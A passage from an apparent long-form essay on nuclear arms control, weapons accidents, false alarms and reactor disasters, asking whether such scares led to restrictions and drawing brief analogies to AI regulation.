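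The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The second phrase prevents a government from evading the ban by calling a bomb test a mining experiment. The treaty allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. It has no time limit, though a party may leave on three months' notice. It does not provide for inspectors or limit how many weapons a country may build.

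On the usual count, American and Soviet tests divide as follows:

| Where the two countries tested | 1945 to 1963 | 1964 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, under water or in space | About 430 | None |
| Underground | About 135 | About 1,180 |

The two countries averaged about 30 tests a year in the first period and about 40 in the second. The ban greatly reduced fallout, and Burr and Montford call it a significant success for public health. They also think it contributed to the arms race by making underground testing routine. The two countries followed even the rule about debris only loosely. Underground tests on both sides sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) has published documents showing that the two governments mostly avoided criticizing each other in public.

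The third agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, came nearly six years after the crisis. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep theirs in return for sharing civilian nuclear technology and vaguely promising to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

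The Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to credit to the Cuban Missile Crisis, because Ireland had first proposed the idea in 1958 and the UN General Assembly had endorsed it unanimously in December 1961. The strongest motives were fears about particular countries, above all China, which tested a bomb in 1964, and West Germany, which the Soviet Union did not want to have any access to nuclear weapons. The two superpowers could agree because the treaty mostly restricted other countries.

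### How much the crisis caused

The best evidence that the missile crisis mattered to the test ban is in the letters that ended the crisis. In his reply to Khrushchev on 28 October, Kennedy named a test ban as a priority for the two leaders. Burr and Montford write that the danger increased both sides' interest in a treaty.

But the treaty's main idea predated the crisis. The United States had suggested a test ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans in 1959 and again in 1961. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles, American and British diplomats formally proposed a draft treaty for such a ban. The Soviet Union rejected it and kept rejecting the idea for about seven months after the crisis. Fear of nuclear war cannot by itself explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in late spring 1963 and not in November 1962.

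China may partly explain the test ban. Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao Zedong was becoming an open break, and a treaty that China was certain to reject would isolate China. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty this way. Kennedy also worried about China, and in March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He hoped a test ban would discourage them. The Cuban Missile Crisis contributed to the break with China, since Mao's government accused Khrushchev of surrendering over Cuba. The crisis may therefore have helped produce the treaty by worsening that quarrel, but this is a much less direct link than in the popular story, where fear of nuclear war led to the agreement.

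Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping in 1963 than they would have two years earlier.

The crisis probably brought forward an agreement whose terms people had already worked out. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows quite well: Bravo and the protest movement drew attention to the problem, nine years of argument produced the proposals, and Cuba changed the politics. With only one such case, nobody can say whether the treaty would have come a year or two later without the crisis.

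Moscow drew another lesson from Cuba. It had backed down partly because it had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States than the United States had aimed at it. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American counterpart soon afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen land-based intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 by the early 1970s, more than the United States. Soviet planners had started some of the missile programmes before the crisis, so the crisis does not explain the whole build-up, but it did not discourage it.

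The political scientist Joseph Nye offered a way to make sense of these mixed results in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). He separated simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the goal. He found that the two governments had learned to different degrees in each of five areas of the nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the make-up of each side's forces.

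The hotline reflects what Nye calls simple learning, in this case about control, because both sides kept competing but could now write to each other faster. The Soviet missile programme also reflects simple learning, because Khrushchev's generals still wanted to deter the United States and concluded that they needed more missiles to do it. A government can therefore respond to a frightening event by becoming both more careful and better armed, as both governments more or less did after 1962.

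### Why this ban was possible

The 1963 treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed largely because it required much less. It prohibited one activity and did not restrict mines, reactors, laboratories or arsenals.

The ban on atmospheric tests was also easy to check from a distance. An atmospheric explosion throws radioactive dust into the wind, and aircraft can collect it thousands of miles away. The United States had detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Neither government had to trust the other or let in inspectors. Underground tests could not be checked this way, so they stayed legal.

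The treaty was a small military sacrifice because weapons designers could still do most of their work underground. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that only testing "in all environments" could keep the country ahead, and their opposition would have led the Senate to reject any treaty. They accepted this one on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring of Soviet tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

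The test ban restrained so little for the same reasons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that it "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race", though it helped slow the spread of weapons by making tests more expensive.

A halt to frontier AI training would do badly by the same standards. It would be broad and very expensive, and a training run produces no fallout for other countries to detect, although a large data centre uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. A rule against releasing unlicensed models, such as the one Hinton wants, looks more like the 1963 treaty, because anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, and in-house models would stay legal, as underground tests did. If a scare does produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing, the test ban suggests they would reach this sort first. It might protect the public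 from some harms without slowing the race.

### The treaties in 2026

The ban on atmospheric tests has held better than almost any other arms control measure. France and China refused to sign it and kept testing above ground for years, but no country has tested in the atmosphere since China did in 1980.

The ban on underground tests that Kennedy failed to get is still not in force. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and 179 countries are now parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). To take effect, the treaty needs ratifications from 44 named countries. It lacks nine of these ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, governments have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three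 decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

That restraint rests mainly on voluntary moratoriums, as it did in 1958, and it now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later official statements did not make clear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights.

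The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) describes four weeks of argument between the United States and Iran, whose nuclear sites American forces had bombed the previous June. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that even a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a replacement for New START had been dropped from the draft. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February.

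Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours disarmament, called the statement "useful but woefully insufficient" in the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington and Moscow have had a way to communicate in a crisis since 1963, and Xi proposed one for all three governments, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

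## False alarms, lost bombs and the war scare of 1983

The Cuban Missile Crisis happened in public, and most people who lived through it knew it was dangerous. Other nuclear near-misses usually lasted minutes or hours, and few people outside the military knew how serious they were. Governments tended to respond by fixing whatever had failed, though in a few cases they also gave something up.

### Lost bombs

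In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. Engineers at Sandia, a government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons safety, had concluded in 1959 that keeping bombs this ready made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". They worried that an accidental explosion might be mistaken for the start of a war, and also about "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Both remarks appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

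On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died, and two bombs fell out, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The breakup pulled out safety pins that a person would normally have had to release, and both bombs began to arm. The first came down by parachute and went through most of the steps towards exploding, but one switch was still set to "safe". The second fell freely and hit the ground so hard that its switch turned to "armed", but the impact also broke the contacts inside the switch, and the bomb's main battery had never started.

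Newspapers reported that the plane had been carrying nuclear weapons, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. In a secret 1969 memo, a Sandia safety supervisor wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The public first read the memo in 2013, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013). The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, compiled twenty years after the crash, says only that "no explosion occurred". Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense three days before the accident, thought the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance", but the flights continued for seven more years.

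In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. A third bomb landed mostly intact, and the fourth sank in the Mediterranean. The US Navy took eighty days to recover it. Air Force press officers were forbidden to confirm that any bomb was missing, so they had to call it "the thing that is not a bomb" when they spoke to reporters. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

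Two years later a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and spread radioactive debris widely. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which publicly refused to allow nuclear weapons on its territory.

Both accidents made it harder for the United States to fly nuclear weapons over other countries' territory. Spain's government said that letting nuclear-armed planes fly over the country again was "out of the question", and Washington had to accept Denmark's position that any such flights over Greenland would require consultation first. The Air Force ended the airborne alert in 1968.

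The accidents probably would not have ended the flights on their own. The Department of Defense also cites the rising cost of the flights and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and be launched quickly in response. The National Security Archive (2013) adds that senior Pentagon officials had been trying to end the programme for years and that the Thule crash gave them the opportunity, or in Kingdon's terms, a policy window.

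The Goldsboro accident probably came closer to a nuclear explosion than those at Palomares and Thule, but it had the least effect on policy. The accidents at Palomares and Thule left obvious contamination in countries whose governments could refuse to allow more bomber flights. North Carolina could not refuse them, and its residents did not know how close the bomb had come to exploding.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

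On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no attack, and ruled the warning false within six minutes.

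Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by a White House military aide. Brown admitted that the incident had caused him "real concern", but he found it reassuring overall because the safeguards had caught the error and people had used good judgement. The cover note to Carter went further and called the system "vindicated". Brown also wrote that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence.

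At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, received a warning that submarines had launched two missiles. Eighteen seconds later, the warning showed more missiles. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. The numbers then changed at random, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks, so officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. The false warning recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

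NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

In a well-known story about one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980, which better fits the time of the call.

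Unlike Goldsboro, these incidents reached the press within days, and Congress investigated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes several sensible repairs. The test messages no longer contained a missile count. NORAD installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to others. In most circumstances, Strategic Air Command's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warnings with data direct from the sensors before sending crews to their planes. NORAD also got a separate centre for testing software. It had asked for an isolated test computer before the 1979 alarm and been told there was no money. The repairs eventually cost more than $16 million.

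The two senators denied that the country had been close to war and wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more critical. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) calls the November and June failures preventable and says that needs identified in three GAO reports since 1978 were still unmet. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, false warnings had by then become less alarming but had not stopped.

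The repairs did not change how quickly the United States was prepared to launch its missiles. The war plan had recently gained an option to launch while an attack was still on its way, which makes a false warning much more dangerous. The option stayed in the plan, although declassified papers found by the National Security Archive (2019) show that William Odom, the aide who forwarded Brown's memo, argued against relying on it that same autumn because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

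The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting and wrote privately that "complacency" about false alarms disturbed him. Brezhnev had a fair point, but he lacked the kind of leverage that Spain and Denmark had through their airspace, because the American warning system needed nothing he could withhold.

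### 1983

Relations were worse still by the autumn of 1983. The United States was about to place new missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected an error, partly because he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he kept the warning from his superiors, but in later interviews he said he had told them it was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, so it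 could not have influenced public opinion or American policy in the 1980s.

On 10 October President Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy the area around Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war, so he had not concluded that the country should have fewer weapons. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November.

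Between those dates, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany, saw Soviet-bloc forces raise their alert level and advised that American forces not do the same.

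American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in a 1990 report, which stayed secret until 2015. The board found that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

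The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), thinks the board was wrong. He traces most of the evidence for a near-war to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. In his view RYaN, the Soviet intelligence project that was supposed to have raised the alarm, was still at the research stage. Historians who have worked in the archives of the former Soviet bloc tend to find much less fear than those who rely on Western papers. Russian memoirs of the period treat the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment and do not mention Able Archer. The KGB's files, the main gap in the evidence, remain closed to most scholars. But one defector's memory and an alert that led to nothing are too little evidence to claim that the world nearly ended that week.

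Reagan's beliefs about Soviet fears mattered more for American policy than the fears themselves. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them no one intended it. In his memoirs he recalled realising that autumn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

### Did the scare lead to the 1987 treaty?

The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the war scare changed Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union. On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a much friendlier speech about the Soviet Union than any he had given before, and spoke of the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until fourteen months later, so Reagan cannot have been responding to him. Fischer attributes the change largely to Able Archer, *The Day After* and a Pentagon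 briefing on nuclear war plans that Reagan found upsetting.

The timing fits, but Reagan had wanted something like the eventual treaty for years. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its equivalents. Even in the March 1983 speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he expressed hope for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. The scare also didn't lead him to delay the new missiles. They began to arrive in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The director of *The Day After* has said that the popular story of Reagan sending him a telegram crediting the film with the treaty is a myth.

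Moscow made most of the concessions. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles also limit American missile defence, and he accepted more or less what Reagan had proposed in 1981. The events of 1983 may have made Reagan more willing to reassure the Soviet Union, which probably helped once there was a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement. That would be a modest contribution, and nobody can separate it from other influences on Reagan, such as his growing confidence in American strength and the approaching 1984 election.

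The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, did far more than the 1963 test ban. It prohibited all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. Each country let the other inspect its missile bases and station inspectors permanently outside one of its factories. Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to allow such inspections.

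In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing the alleged violation and the fact that the treaty did not bind China. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but withdrew that promise in August 2025.

### Learning from disasters that did not happen

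Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied the American accidents and false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. One holds that training, backup systems and learning from mistakes can make them almost perfectly safe. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", holds that serious accidents are inevitable where a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresees and faults spread too quickly for anyone to stop. Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found that the record supported Perrow's theory better.

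One of his examples is the bomber that crashed at Thule. To guard against false alarms, the Air Force had it circling the base so that the crew could report whether the base was under attack if the early-warning radar there went silent. If the crash had set off a bomb, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, and would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that a war had begun.

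Sagan also doubted Brown's view that human judgement had proved reliable. The false alarms came when nobody expected an attack. In a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, the same officers might have reacted differently.

Avoiding disaster a few times is also weak evidence of safety. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held four conferences to assess a possible threat to North America, three prompted by false data and one by a Soviet missile test. If each had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all four safely would still have been about two-thirds (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Officials did have better evidence than survival alone, because they could see how quickly their staff caught the errors, but they had seen this only in calm periods.

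Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that factors outside anyone's control prevented some nuclear disasters. He thinks historians and officials who credit good management for these escapes become overconfident about the next crisis.

A laboratory experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) suggests how this happens. Participants judged a fictional manager who had cut corners on a space mission. They rated him about as highly when luck saved the mission as when it went smoothly, and much lower when it failed, though his decisions were the same each time.

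In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on or wait. A severe storm was 95 percent likely, and driving through one carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups gave the same odds of failure when asked, so the earlier escapes had made those odds feel less dangerous without changing people's estimates. However, losing a simulated rover harms nobody, and governments do not make decisions the way individuals do.

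People do not always react this way. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people about hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks after an earlier escape if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The first reading seems to be much more common, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists.

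Most of the nuclear cases can be read as either "the system worked" or "we were lucky". At Goldsboro the switch did what its designers intended, but it was also the last thing preventing an explosion. The people who ran the system usually made the official judgement, and they had reasons to conclude that the system had worked. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not show how safe some older weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials decided that further study would be enough, because no bomb had yet exploded by accident.

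But believing that luck had saved the country was not enough to change policy. McNamara believed that luck had prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, yet bombers kept carrying hydrogen bombs over American towns. The flights ended after accidents had done visible damage, at a time when foreign governments could refuse to cooperate and the Air Force had missiles that could do much of the same job.

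An AI company that stops one of its own systems from causing harm is in much the same position as NORAD in 1979. It can truthfully say that its safeguards worked, and it will usually know more about the incident than anyone who doubts this. The incident will probably lead to a better safeguard, which is worth having but does not restrict development. A restriction would be more likely if the incident harmed people outside the company, particularly in a country that could deny the company customers, chips or electricity. Even then, AI developers have no substitute to fall back on, like the missiles that made the bomber flights easier to give up.

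## The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Both Hinton and Russell's unnamed executive chose Chernobyl as their comparison. It was the worst of three well-known power reactor meltdowns. All three became public within days, unlike most of the near-misses with bombs and warning systems, and all three led to new rules. Several countries also gave up nuclear power or promised to, while others kept building reactors.

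### What each accident changed

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member Presidential Commission to investigate. The NRC later tightened its rules on operator training, emergency planning, radiation protection and how people interact with the machinery.

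The companies that ran the reactors also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to raise standards of training and management, as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts. INPO sends engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, an arrangement the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Competitors accept the inspections because an accident at the worst-run plant would hurt all of them.

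The explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a study backed by the United Nations later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. It acknowledged the accident publicly on 28 April, after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation.

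The first international response, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, dealt with that silence by requiring governments to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose fallout could matter to another country. Governments adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

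They adopted a second treaty the same day, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, which lets each country decide whether to help and on what terms. Like the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, these agreements came quickly because they required very little of governments.

Rules about the reactors themselves took longer, until the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It requires members to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to submit reports on their own plants for other members to review, but it has no penalties. Reactor operators had meanwhile founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which extended INPO's mutual inspections to other countries. Engineers also modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and seven of them still run in Russia, according to Hinderstein's *Chernobyl Is Still a Current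 Event, Forty Years Later* (2026).

Italy went furthest, closing its few reactors after a 1987 referendum and building no more. In Ukraine, anti-nuclear campaigners made reactors an issue in the 1990 elections, and parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes. Ukraine dropped the moratorium early, in 1993, when it was short of energy. Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors were running again by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until December 2000.

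On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but about 150,000 people left their homes, and Japanese authorities link more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath.

Within days of the Fukushima accident, Germany's government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. These decisions returned Germany to a policy it had recently left. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' permitted lives only a few months before the accident.

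Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. It never banned nuclear power, but each reactor that stopped for routine maintenance after the accident stayed off. A new regulator wrote stricter standards, and companies had to meet them and get local politicians' consent before restarting a reactor. No reactor in the country produced electricity from September 2013 to August 2015.

### The same accidents, different decisions

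France had 43 reactors in 1985 and 58 by the early 2000s, and it began building some of them after Chernobyl. China connected its first power reactor to the grid in 1991. It paused approvals of new reactors for about a year and a half after Fukushima, and now has one of the largest fleets in the world. Even West Germany finished the reactors it was building when Chernobyl exploded, and three of them were the country's last to close, in 2023.

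Public support for nuclear power fell in many places. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of it dropped from 35 to 22 percent after Chernobyl. But Hinderstein points out that in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, a sharp loss of support after 1986 did not lead to lasting phase-outs until after Fukushima, 25 years later.

Nohrstedt (2005) used the case of Sweden to examine the advocacy coalition framework, a theory that describes policy as a long contest between alliances of politicians, officials, companies and campaigners, each held together by shared beliefs. According to the theory, major change requires an outside shock. Nohrstedt thought this left out the important step between the shock and the decision. Politicians might change a policy after an accident because they had learned something about reactors or because they saw an advantage in changing it.

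A dispute over nuclear power had broken up Sweden's coalition government in 1978, and another election was due in September 1979. The opposition Social Democrats had resisted a referendum on nuclear power, but they agreed to one a few days after Three Mile Island. Nohrstedt concluded from internal documents that political strategy explained this reversal better than learning from the accident did. The party was divided over nuclear power, and holding the referendum after the election would keep the issue out of the campaign.

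Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The vote was only advisory, and none of the options favoured nuclear energy, according to *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group. Parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010. But the winning option let companies finish the plants they had started, so the number of working reactors doubled from six at the time of the referendum to twelve in 1985.

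Chernobyl caused heavy fallout in some regions of Sweden. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared the radioactive caesium in each municipality's soil with its election results. After adjusting for earlier attitudes to nuclear power, he found that voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to support the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Yet the government decided after the accident not to speed up the phase-out of nuclear power. Nohrstedt later used newly released government papers to study that decision. He found that pressure from the anti-nuclear side could not explain it, and that ministers' own reasoning about the accident and their political calculations explained it better. In 1988 parliament agreed to close two reactors early, but it abandoned the plan three years later.

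### Who made use of Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), argues that coal, oil and gas interests used the fear after Chernobyl to turn democracies against nuclear power.

They began with the 34 countries that have ever had a power reactor and compared the yearly change in the number operating before and after 1986. On average, each country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. The fall was about 0.7 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and there was almost none in the others. After adjusting for national income or for each country's long-term trend, there is a fall in both groups, but it is much larger in the democracies. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown was greater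 in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves.

The economists matched donations from 381 fossil-fuel firms with votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power before Chernobyl, but became less likely to do so afterwards, mainly in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles in the months after it.

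The evidence that the firms gave more money is weaker. The draft estimates that their donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle, but this result is only marginally significant, and the cycle began more than a year before the explosion. Among firms that donated at all, there was no clear increase until after Fukushima.

The British evidence is simpler. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and coal and nuclear power competed to supply the same grid. From 1983 to 1989, the monthly anti-nuclear speeches of members sponsored by miners' unions rose by 0.128 more than other members', when the average member made 0.021 a month. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' members did not start talking more about health or clean water, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.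 The speeches do not show an effect on government decisions, however. The government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in 1987. In 1989 it shelved the reactors planned to follow, after its attempt to privatise the industry had exposed how much nuclear electricity cost.

In Kingdon's terms, the fossil-fuel companies and the miners acted as policy entrepreneurs, and the donations and speeches are fairly good evidence of this. It is much less certain how many reactors the lobbying prevented, because the nuclear industry was already in trouble.

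### A decline that had already begun

American power companies placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40 percent of all the cancelled reactors were cancelled before 1979.

Utilities had expected electricity demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, as it had in the 1960s. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew by about 3 percent. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than they need at the busiest hour, and by 1975 they had 35 percent. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was disastrous for anyone borrowing to build a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. A 1978 law also let independent producers compete to supply electricity, so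 investors had to carry risks that utilities had once passed on to their customers. Koomey accepts that the accident delayed some reactors under construction and made them more expensive, but thinks the other causes together mattered more for new orders.

The same problem affects the estimates about Chernobyl, because Makarin and colleagues count reactors in operation, and a reactor that started up in 1985 had usually been ordered more than ten years earlier. The American total kept rising after Three Mile Island because companies were finishing old projects, and it levelled off when few were left to finish. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the same graph as evidence that Chernobyl ended construction in the United States and that Three Mile Island had very little effect. Koomey's figures on orders suggest that the decisive years were in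 the 1970s, before either accident.

People can mistakenly credit an accident with a restriction in this way when the industry was already slowing down for other reasons. Anyone who compares AI development before and after a disaster could make the same mistake if investors had already begun to lose patience. There is little sign of that in late 2026, so a major AI disaster now would strike a much stronger industry than American nuclear power was by 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

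### What people burned instead

Countries without reactors got much of their electricity from coal and gas. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to compare the air over cities before and after a nuclear plant opened nearby. Pollution fell when the plants started up, and the researchers estimate that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They then multiplied the yearly shortfall of 0.301 reactors per country by 34 countries and 38 years, which gave about 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. They concluded that the world had lost about 318 million years of life as a result.

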